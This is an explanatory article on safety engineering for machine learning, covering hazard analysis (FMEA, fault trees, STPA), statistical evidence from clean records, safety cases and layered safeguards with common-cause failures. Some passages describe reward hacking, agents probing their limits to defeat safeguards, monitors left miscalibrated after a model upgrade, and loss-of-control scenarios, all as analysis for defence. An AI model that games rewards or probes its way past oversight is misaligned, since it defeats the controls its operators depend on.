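# Safety engineering practices for machine learning systems: layered defences, fault tolerance, incident reporting and safety culture

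## What safety engineering is and how a trained model differs from an engineered part

Safety engineering means designing and running systems so that the harm they do to people, property and the environment stays within limits society will tolerate. Most of its formal methods date from the decades after the Second World War. NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013) describes several industries developing them in parallel, each under its own pressure. The Atomic Energy Commission was debating the safety of nuclear power in public, civil aviation had to persuade sceptical passengers to fly, chemical companies were running larger plants with more lethal contents, and the US Department of Defense was developing ballistic missiles. These methods have helped make commercial flying very safe. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts the fatality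 risk on commercial jets in 2022 at 0.11 per million flights, which means a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years without a fatal accident.

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, that nobody wrote by hand. A training algorithm adjusts those numbers step by step to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. Engineers now put such models into cars and medical devices, and companies run language models as agents, which take actions through tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Whether older safety engineering practices work for these systems depends on what the practices assume about a system's parts and the people who run it, and a trained model violates several of those assumptions.

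### Hazards, faults and failures

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a delivery robot that drives too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, the robot may harm no one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a pioneer of the field, uses the word only for states that a system should never be in. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) explains that this definition lets designers require the system to avoid such states, even when they cannot control the other conditions that an accident needs.

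An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or broke a limit set for it. It is an incident if the robot hits a pedestrian, or if it exceeds its speed limit on an empty street. A near miss could easily have become an incident but did not. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* describes one. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it. The pilot, who had taught himself to fly the plane on its engines alone, landed safely. The manufacturer blamed a baggage handler and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing the door. In March 1974, a cargo door opened on a full DC-10 near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died.

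*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. A fault is a defect, an error is the wrong internal state that the defect causes, and a failure is the wrong behaviour that others then see. Suppose the people who labelled pictures for a car's object detector often missed cyclists at dusk. The trained detector now contains a fault, which stays dormant until a cyclist appears at dusk. Then the detector's internal score for "cyclist" comes out too low (the error) and it reports an empty road (the failure). For the car as a whole, that failure is only another fault. If a laser scanner registers the cyclist, the car brakes and the fault does not lead to a failure of the car.

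Reliability and safety are also easy to confuse. A reliable part keeps meeting its specification, whereas safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. Leveson argues that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", using the example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls and a valve that releases gas as the pressure rises has less reliable parts but is safer as a whole.

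Accidents can happen when no part has failed, and in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* she says this is increasingly common in systems that contain a lot of software. The fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 comes close to such a case. The car was on "Autopilot" when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it. In Dobbe's account, US investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a crossing lorry, and that the design let drivers stop paying attention for long stretches. Much of the discussion of safety in machine learning concerns two kinds of reliability, accuracy and robustness (the stability of a model's output under small changes to its input). Improving them makes harmful mistakes rarer but does not address what happens when one occurs.

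### Four families of safe design

Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorted them into four families: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe failure and procedural safeguards. They argued that the principles make more sense if we distinguish risk, where the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, from uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown and the outcomes themselves may be too. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, imagines a shipbuilder whose calculations show that a new ship is practically unsinkable and that lifeboats would waste money. A good engineer would still fit the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong.

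Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, applied both the families and this distinction to trained models. Ordinary training looks for the model h with the smallest average loss on m examples,

(1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the model's output h(xᵢ) lies from the correct answer yᵢ. This deals with risk, provided that the examples resemble the cases the model will meet in use. It does not deal with the possibility that they are different. And a good average is small comfort where a hospital will use a diagnostic model on only a handful of patients.

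Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of containing it, as airship builders do when they avoid hydrogen. Varshney's equivalent for machine learning is a model simple enough for people to read, without any inputs that have no causal connection to the outcome. One classifier that told dogs from bears turned out to rely on snow in the background. With a readable model, somebody could notice the snow and remove it as an input. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that explaining a complex model after the fact does not count, because the explanation is not the rule the model actually uses. This is perhaps the least practical part of the scheme today, since few developers would give up large neural networks for readable models. Still, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) counts the removal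 of hazards among the most effective approaches to safety, and redundancy among the least effective and most costly. Designers can also remove hazards without changing the model by taking away its access to whatever could do harm, for instance by giving an agent no means of making payments.

Safety reserves are the extra strength in a bridge that can carry twice its heaviest expected load. For a model, the unknown load is the set of conditions it will meet, such as the mix of patients at the next hospital. Call these conditions θ. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of model h under θ, and R*(θ) the loss of the best model that designers could have chosen had they known θ. In robust training, designers look for the h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) − R*(θ) over all θ. The analogy with the bridge is loose because a safety factor, as Hansson notes, also compensates for unknown failure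 mechanisms and human error in the design. Extra steel helps against many loads that no one foresaw, but a robust model has a margin only over the values of θ that someone thought to include.

A dead man's handle is an example of safe failure because it stops the train when the driver falls asleep. A classifier can do something similar with a "reject option": when its confidence is low, it gives no answer and a person takes over the case. Classifiers tend to report low confidence near the boundary between two categories, but an input unlike anything in the training data may lie far from that boundary and so receive a high confidence score, even though distance from the boundary means very little there. Varshney proposes always sending inputs with rare combinations of features to a person. This works only where the person has time to look, and for systems that act within milliseconds, Varshney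 and Alemzadeh see no option except an automatic stop.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the core design, such as audits, staff training and posted warnings. Varshney suggests software that guides and warns non-specialists as they choose training data and set up tests. Another suggestion is to publish data as well as code, since a model's behaviour depends as much on its data as on its code. Real systems usually combine several kinds of measure in series, which safety writers picture as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes seldom line up.

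### From the first papers to the National Academies

Varshney's paper was an early attempt to apply general safety principles to machine learning, and later authors tried them on particular systems. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the four families to self-driving cars, described inherently safe AI as far out of reach, and concentrated on safe failure and safety margins. Dobbe started from Leveson's work instead and argued that technical choices about a model cannot by themselves make an AI system safe, because hazards also arise from how people and institutions use it. The National Academies report, published in October 2025, covers physical systems such as automated vehicles, health care robots and the power grid, but not chatbots, and describes the state of knowledge at the end of 2024.

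The National Academies committee's first finding was that machine learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods, standards and cultures, and little contact with each other. To show how far apart the two fields are, the committee compared the 97.0% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common requirement for safety-critical systems, an error rate of one in a billion. The classifier's error rate is thirty million times higher. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the classifier's rate counts mistakes per picture and safety standards usually count dangerous failures per hour of operation, but the classifier is unlikely to meet the requirement in any units. The committee concluded that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone, and that engineers must design systems that reach the required rate even though their trained components do not.

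The report also found that machine learning brings both opportunities and new risks to physical systems. Trained components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical use, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. Putting them into physical systems safely will require a new engineering discipline, as well as new standards, regulations and test methods. The committee also wanted independent bodies to analyse incidents in the field, including near misses. In March 2026, the New Lines Institute (2026) still saw the difficulty of fitting machine learning into safety-critical uses as sharply limiting its productive impact.

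### Five ways in which a trained model is different

**No complete specification exists.** An engineer who orders a brake valve can write down what it must do and test it against that document, but nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Training examples take the place of the specification, and they are always incomplete, as the National Academies committee observes, because no one can collect every possible input. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two known ones will get a response between theirs. Neural networks sometimes violate this assumption. A change too small for the human eye to notice made AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label a school bus as an ostrich. Tests can still show that a model is wrong about a particular input, but not that the testers have tried every kind of input that matters.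 The lack of a complete specification also hampers hazard analysis, which normally starts from what each part is supposed to do.

**Failures are systematic.** Springs and bearings wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate, replace parts on a schedule and carry spares. A trained model does not wear out. Its faults are present when training ends, and the same input will trigger them repeatedly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a bad answer may appear on one try and not the next, but the tendency to produce it is built in. Ordinary software also has systematic faults, and software engineers have many techniques for dealing with them. Most of those techniques start from a specification, so the committee found them generally incompatible with machine learning.

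**Copies share every defect.** Copies of a trained model are identical, unlike bolts from one batch, which differ slightly in strength. If one car in a fleet misreads a certain road sign, every car with the same software is liable to misread it. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause "related faults". If a part and its backup fail independently, each once in a thousand uses, both fail together once in a million. If they are copies of one deterministic model and receive the same input, they fail together once in a thousand, so the backup adds no protection.

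**Behaviour changes with the input data and with each retraining.** A medical imaging model trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for military veterans, even though the model has not changed. Training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones, and some cases that were rare in the training data are common at the new hospital. Dietterich (2025) stresses in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that statistical learning theory offers guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If most inputs in actual use come from a region that the training data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. A measured failure rate therefore applies to a model only for the population of inputs on which it was measured.

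The National Academies committee treats a continuing loop of detecting novelty, collecting data and retraining as a requirement for systems that work in open settings, where new kinds of vehicle or new diseases can appear. An aircraft maker that redesigns a door hinge does not usually have to re-examine the radio, but retraining can alter numbers throughout a model. A correction for one type of vehicle may disturb the handling of another, and tests of the old version become weaker evidence about the new one.

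**Agents search for weaknesses in their environment.** A flawed valve meets the conditions that expose its flaw only by chance, whereas an agent with a goal tries one action after another until something works. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding whatever raises a score, so it strengthens successful methods whether or not the designers intended them. Getting a high score by an unintended method is called reward hacking. The model may exploit a bug in the scoring script or a permission that somebody forgot to withdraw.

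In a study of a runway detection system that Dietterich presents, 0.6% of randomly sampled conditions fell in regions where the detector failed, compared with 57.2% of conditions chosen by an optimisation method. That method was a testing tool designed to find failures, which is not normally an agent's purpose, so the numbers do not carry over directly, though an agent that probes its limits would probably also reach failures more often than random sampling would. Avižienis and colleagues already allow for human or software intruders who try to exceed their authority, but treat them as part of the system's environment. An agent that probes its limits is part of the system itself, and if engineers measure the failure rate of its safeguards under random conditions, their figure may be far too low.

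## Finding hazards and showing that they are covered

Engineers can judge a safeguard only if they know what it should guard against. They use hazard analysis to list the hazards, ideally while the design is still easy to change. Someone then has to show that the finished system deals with every hazard on the list. Both tasks are harder with trained models. Without a complete specification, it is hard to say what counts as a malfunction, and the worst failures are often too rare to appear in a test of reasonable length.

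### Broken parts and unsafe actions

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. A team lists everything a component or process has to do, then the ways each function could go wrong, as Rismani, Shelby and colleagues explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). For each of these "failure modes", the team records the effect, the cause and any check that might catch it. Teams commonly then score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, multiply the three scores into a "risk priority number", and address the failure modes with the highest numbers first.

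Suppose one function of a hospital's sepsis model is to read blood test results. The laboratory might change its units, causing the model to mistake a dangerous value for a normal one. If this failure mode scores 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for detection difficulty, the scores multiply to 216. The scores are only rankings, so their product is less exact than it looks. A rare but fatal failure that scores 10, 1 and 5 gets 50 and ranks below a nuisance that scores 4 on every scale and gets 64.

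A fault tree works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from one outcome that must not happen and traces its causes back to simple events. An "or" gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an "and" gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, a baby with sepsis goes untreated for several hours if no warning reaches the doctor and the doctor does not suspect sepsis unaided. No warning reaches the doctor if the model raises no alert or if nobody reads the alert. Suppose the model raises no alert in 10% of cases and staff overlook 5% of the alerts that do appear. Then 14.5% of cases go without a warning. If unaided doctors would miss 20% of cases, 2.9% of cases go untreated (0.145 × 0.20), provided that the two kinds of miss are unrelated. Engineers often use the two methods together. Of the 11 studies with fault trees in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis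 in radiation therapy*, only two relied on fault trees alone.

Both methods are used mainly to find things that can break. Analysts use Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find actions that would be dangerous in some situation, whether or not anything has broken. STPA describes a system as a set of controllers and the processes they control. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. It issues commands, called control actions, receives feedback, and chooses its next command based on its model of the process, which may be wrong.

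Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Then they draw the control structure, with commands running down and feedback running up. For each control action, they ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could come about (a "loss scenario") and write requirements to prevent it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a scenario need not contain a fault.

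### A sepsis alarm, from losses to requirements

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in premature babies its early signs resemble those of other conditions. A hospital in the Netherlands developed a linear model that estimates the risk of sepsis before doctors suspect it. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to the model while it was running in "shadow mode", meaning it produced predictions but clinicians did not use them.

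The main loss is a baby's death or injury, caused by late treatment or by giving antibiotics to a healthy baby. Other losses include staff time, the doctors' credibility, patient privacy and quality of care. The analysis lists three hazards in using the model on the ward: the doctor misunderstands its output, wrongly diagnoses sepsis and prescribes antibiotics, or diagnoses sepsis too late.

In the control loop, the doctor orders blood cultures from the laboratory, and diagnoses and treats the baby. The alarm's place in the loop depends on hospital policy. It is feedback to doctors if they may ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, it is in effect a controller above them, even though it is still labelled "decision support". Checking the model's accuracy would not reveal this difference.

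With four questions for each of three control actions (order a test, treat the baby, raise the alarm), Rismani and colleagues arrived at twelve unsafe actions. They traced these to causes such as delayed feedback, a doctor's wrong picture of the baby's condition and alarm fatigue, but stopped before writing requirements. For the alarm, requirements could look like this:

| Unsafe action | How it could come about | Possible requirement |
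|---|---|---|
| No alert although the risk is high | A blood result is missing and the program fills in a normal value | The program displays "no score" when a key input is missing, and nurses keep to their usual checks |
| Alert comes too late | Results wait in a queue before the program reads them | The program computes a new score within a fixed time of each result and reports any delay |
| Alert for a baby without sepsis | The doctor trusts the score without knowing what raised it | The alert displays the readings behind it, and the doctor records a separate assessment before prescribing |
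| Too many alerts | The threshold is low and the program repeats alerts for the same baby | The hospital sets a limit on alerts per shift and groups the repeats |

These requirements conflict, since a lower threshold misses fewer cases but raises more false alarms. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product that hundreds of US hospitals use, shows how steep the trade-off is. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the product's first version, at standard settings, caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

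The second version performs better, but not everywhere. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The area under the curve, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the alert burden was high.

That burden looks heavier when counted by prediction than by patient. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, 14.5% of the patients whom the model flagged went on to develop sepsis. Counted by individual prediction, only about 4% of alerts were correct, or roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Nurses experience individual alerts, so the prediction count is the relevant one for the last row of the table. An analyst who started from the model's accuracy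 could easily have chosen the patient count instead.

It is also uncertain whether prompt responses to alerts save lives. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reviews a hospital study that found 18.7% lower mortality, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. But the study did not assign prompt responses at random, and staff may respond faster on better-staffed shifts or to patients who are more obviously ill.

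### Trials on machine learning

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies, all of whom worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, about failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA). The interviewer introduced each method for about five minutes and then discussed it for ten. Participants said that their current practice lacked a systematic process and that both methods would provide one. They could readily name failure modes but doubted that they could find them all. Several thought it hard to divide a trained model into functions, because its abilities are spread across the whole network. They liked that STPA begins with the people who might suffer a loss, but they did not know where to draw the boundary around a general-purpose model with so many uses.

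Most of the participants' worries were about their employers. Product teams earn recognition for launches, and one product manager said the methods "are so far from where our engineering culture is at". The participants had no background in safety engineering and were giving first impressions, so the study is better evidence of obstacles to adoption than of whether the methods find hazards.

The 2024 study that included the sepsis alarm also covered a text-to-image system and an insulin pump controlled by reinforcement learning. It found that the steps of STPA carried over, with some additions. The most important addition was a kind of loss scenario in which retraining or wider use changes a model's abilities faster than anyone adjusts the safeguards. Traditional STPA puts little emphasis on this because it mostly deals with systems whose abilities are fixed.

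Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that the published safety frameworks of leading AI companies mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. He also reports the closest thing to a measured benefit of STPA, though it comes from ordinary software. Two Google engineers spent five months on STPA part-time and found defects in a service. The analysis took little effort, and doing it at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, although that judgement was made in hindsight.

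*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) is a fuller application to frontier AI. It analyses an imaginary AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, based on what real companies have published. It sets FMEA and fault trees aside because these trace harm to failures of individual parts, and because a gradual loss of control may have no identifiable triggering event. One of the eight hazards it lists is that safeguards do not match the abilities of the model in use. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that safeguards must match or exceed the model's abilities at all times. If they do not, a second-level constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model.

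One unsafe action is for the oversight team to stop an agent only after it has done damage. The team may have recognised the problem in time but needed an approval that took too long, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Both can happen without any part failing, and testing the model alone would miss them. Using a companion method, Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone with authority to expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with authority to cut it back.

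The researchers acknowledge that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. They could neither confirm that their hazards occur nor rank them, because they had no operating data. They also used language models to propose loss scenarios, which could skew the list. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such AI-assisted tools. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls, a report that goes out with validation errors unresolved, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

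Together, these studies are good evidence that STPA finds hazards that tests of a model miss, but they do not show how many hazards STPA itself misses. A fair test would have separate teams analyse the same system with different methods and compare their lists of hazards with the incidents of the following years.

### What a clean record proves

For each hazard, engineers need evidence that it is rare enough. Often the best evidence they have is that nothing has gone wrong so far, and a simple calculation shows how much that is worth. Suppose each of n independent trials fails with the same probability p. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

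(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and using ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 1,000 trials without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. If the rate were higher, 1,000 trials would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

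In 2016, researchers at RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles in 2013 and 32,719 people died on the roads, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

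One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74. Proving an actual improvement takes far more driving. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. It also criticises RAND and others for relying on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for records with zero to ten fatal crashes.

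At the time of RAND's calculation, no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles. In September 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported more than 270 million miles without a human driver through the end of June. Its total was 220.6 million in March, so at that pace it would have passed 275 million in July. But the announcement gives no separate count of deaths, which the rule of three requires.

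The injury figures are more informative because injuries are common enough to count. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a difference of 841. That implies about 185 crashes instead of an expected 1,025 or so, a gap far too wide for chance. Crashes with serious injuries or worse were down by 95%. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis by the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, also found fewer crashes. It covers roughly the first 50 million driverless miles and counts 64 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police.

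The size of the advantage depends on the comparison, however. By Waymo's numbers, human drivers have about 380 injury crashes per 100 million miles on the same streets, whereas RAND's national figure was 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. The two are not equivalent, because Waymo uses benchmarks for surface streets, where collisions per mile are more frequent than on motorways, and official statistics miss many minor injuries. Still, most of the advantage would disappear against the national figure. For deaths, the national rate is probably too lenient a benchmark for a city taxi, since it includes fast rural roads, where crashes kill more often. The record is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in the cities where they have driven, but it is weaker evidence about deaths and weaker still about other places.

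### When the system or its surroundings change

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same system under the same conditions. Waymo's 270 million miles come from Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. By July 2026 the company was preparing driverless service in Las Vegas, San Diego, Tampa and Denver, where it snows, and was adapting its software to a new vehicle. Each step takes the cars outside the operating domain of the earlier record (the range of conditions for which engineers designed and tested them).

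Strictly speaking, a new version of the software resets n to zero. Suppose a fleet drives 16 million miles a month, roughly Waymo's pace in the spring of 2026, and receives a new model every month. A month without a death would show only that the current model causes fewer than 19 deaths per 100 million miles, about 17 times the human rate. Nobody applies this rule so strictly, and rightly so, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged. But counting the old miles then requires an argument about how similar the two versions are. Developers can support that argument by running both versions on the same recorded situations, especially those where the old version nearly failed.

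A new model can also weaken existing safeguards, even if they haven't changed. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that upgrades its coding agent overnight while its monitors remain calibrated to the old one. The monitors' test results are still accurate for the old agent, but the company no longer uses it.

Even when nothing changes, trials may be less independent than they look. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The researchers calculated how often each model would get a single answer right and, as a stricter measure, how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times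 each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on single answers but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If errors were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-answer accuracy of 97.8% would give it a 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, chance of 16 correct answers in a row. The measured figure was 92.4%, because the model's errors are concentrated in certain questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Repeating a question therefore adds little information. If a developer runs 100 test scenarios 30 times each without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for a model this consistent is closer to 3 in 100 than to the 3 in 3,000 that independent trials would give.

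Variants of a question, however, do add information. Failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on the others in its family, and among the top 12 models, most of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. Each hazard therefore needs many different test cases, because a model that answers three questions correctly can still fail a fourth that looks almost the same. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort also reduced its consistency from 80.5% to 63.1%, so an operator who makes that switch to save money can't rely on test results from the high setting.

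Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so these percentages do not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Individual human raters solved 90.8% of the original questions on which the variants were based.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top-level claim for the sepsis alarm might be that the alarm is safe enough for one particular ward with its present staffing. Narrower claims support it, with at least one for each hazard. The claim that late alerts do not delay treatment could rest on two others: that the program computes scores within ten minutes of a blood result, and that doctors see the alerts promptly. Computer logs from shadow mode can support the first but not the second, because doctors do not respond to alerts in shadow mode. The hospital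 would need a supervised trial to test the second. Setting out the argument this way reveals missing evidence that would be easy to overlook in a folder of good test results.

A safety case can only cover the hazards that someone has listed. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, developers cannot be highly confident that they have found every significant one, however good their evidence about those they did find. He also cites a prediction that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases, because adequate security and protection against deceptive models are so hard to achieve. He thinks STPA would still help these companies better understand the risks they are accepting.

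The most developed standards are for vehicles. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case that addresses long lists of topics, and it calls for independent assessment, but it does not prescribe a design, test or number of miles. ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for developers to derive the component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, manage training and test data as part of the safety work, analyse how the component could fall short, and assemble an assurance argument that they keep under review once the vehicle is on the road. As a "publicly available specification", it is a provisional document that ISO must eventually replace or withdraw. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the automated driving system as a whole.

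Carlucci and colleagues found in 2026 that general-purpose AI had no established risk-management standard and that proposals were still preliminary. One reason is that a general-purpose model lacks the defined task and operating domain that vehicle standards can start from.

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them tend to act as advocates. They usually work for the developer and know which conclusion it wants, so they look for evidence that the system is safe and find it. Leveson has long criticised safety cases on this ground. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for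 some thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and misjudged the fire hazard that probably destroyed the plane.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the same bias affects every other way of approving a system, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to challenge. This is persuasive only if critics have the time, access and authority to challenge it. Developers can help by completing the hazard analysis before they collect the evidence, paying a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, and recording unresolved doubts in the case itself. UL 4600 adds safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can prove a claim in the case false while the system is in use. If the case for the sepsis alarm claims that doctors respond within fifteen minutes, the hospital has to track response times. A rise to forty minutes would show that the claim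 is false, even if no baby has yet been harmed.

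## Layers of defence and the failures they share

Every safeguard fails sometimes, and those for trained models fail more often than most. Defence in depth means arranging several safeguards so that harm occurs only if they all fail. It lets engineers build a fairly safe system out of mediocre safeguards, but only if the safeguards fail for different reasons.

### Five levels and the Swiss cheese model

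A nuclear reactor keeps its radioactive material behind several physical barriers: the ceramic fuel itself, the metal tubes around it, the steel vessel and pipes of the cooling system, and the containment building. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, 1996) sets out five levels of measures that protect these barriers and the people outside them. Each level is there in case the one before it fails. The right-hand column gives a rough equivalent for a deployed AI system.

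| Level | At a nuclear plant | For a deployed AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, careful construction | Screened training data, and training that makes the model refuse harmful requests and keep to its limits |
| 2. Detect and correct deviations | Instruments and control systems that bring the reactor back within its limits | Filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of what an agent does |
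| 3. Control the accidents that designers planned for | Emergency cooling | Permissions and isolation, which restrict what a misbehaving agent can reach |
| 4. Limit severe accidents | Improvised cooling, measures to save the containment building | Staff shut the system down, cancel its passwords and repair the damage |
| 5. Limit harm outside | Evacuation, shelter, iodine tablets | The operator warns the people affected and helps them recover |

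The match is loose. A nuclear plant relies mostly on level 1, because its designers can calculate how a pipe will behave. Nobody can do that for a trained model, so AI operators have to rely more on the later levels, which are also less developed. Towns near reactors have evacuation plans, but few AI operators have anything similar for the outsiders whom an agent might harm, and an operator cannot get stolen data back. Permissions and isolation, the most conventional part of the right-hand column, are especially useful alongside a neural network because they are ordinary software, which tends to fail for different reasons.

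The psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In *Human error: models and management* (2000), Reason added that the holes keep opening, closing and moving. Some holes come from "active failures", the slips and violations of people working directly with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", such as a poor design or a shortage of staff, which managers and designers may have created years earlier.

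A single latent condition can make a hole in the same place in every slice, so an extra slice doesn't always help as much as people often assume. In March 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima nuclear plant. The plant had many backup generators, but most stood low enough for the tsunami that followed to reach, and it flooded nearly all of them, along with much of the equipment that distributed their power.

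### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose three safeguards check an agent's actions, and each misses 5% of the dangerous ones. If they fail independently, all three miss a dangerous action with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. A fourth independent safeguard with the same miss rate would reduce this to one in 160,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a common cause that defeats all the safeguards at once. That cause alone lets through 0.1 × 5% = 0.5% of dangerous actions. Each safeguard's remaining misses, 4.5% of dangerous actions, are independent and add 0.045³, or about 0.009%. The total is about 0.51% of dangerous actions, roughly 40 times as much as before.

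Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. They developed it in the 1970s for nuclear plants, and β (beta) stands for the share of a part's failures that have a common cause. For n safeguards that each miss a fraction p, the fraction that gets through is approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ.

Extra safeguards shrink only the second term. With p at 5%, the formula gives these results:

| β | Three safeguards let through | Four safeguards let through |
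|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0125% | 0.0006% |
| 1% | 0.062% | 0.051% |
| 10% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

At a β of 10%, the fourth safeguard adds almost no protection. Halving β to 5% would help far more, cutting the total to about 0.26%. So would a much weaker fourth safeguard that failed independently of the others. Even if it missed 20% of dangerous actions, it would cut the total from 0.51% to 0.10%.

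The model is crude because it assumes that a common cause always defeats every safeguard, whereas a real one may defeat two out of three. Engineers have since developed more detailed versions. But the simple model still shows that a developer who multiplies the miss rates of several safeguards without measuring β could easily be wrong by a factor of 40.

### Estimating beta for AI safeguards

For valves and pumps, engineers estimate β from records of several parts failing together. When they have few records, they use questionnaires about, for instance, whether the parts share a room, a design or a maintenance crew. The questionnaire in IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, gives values of up to about 10%.

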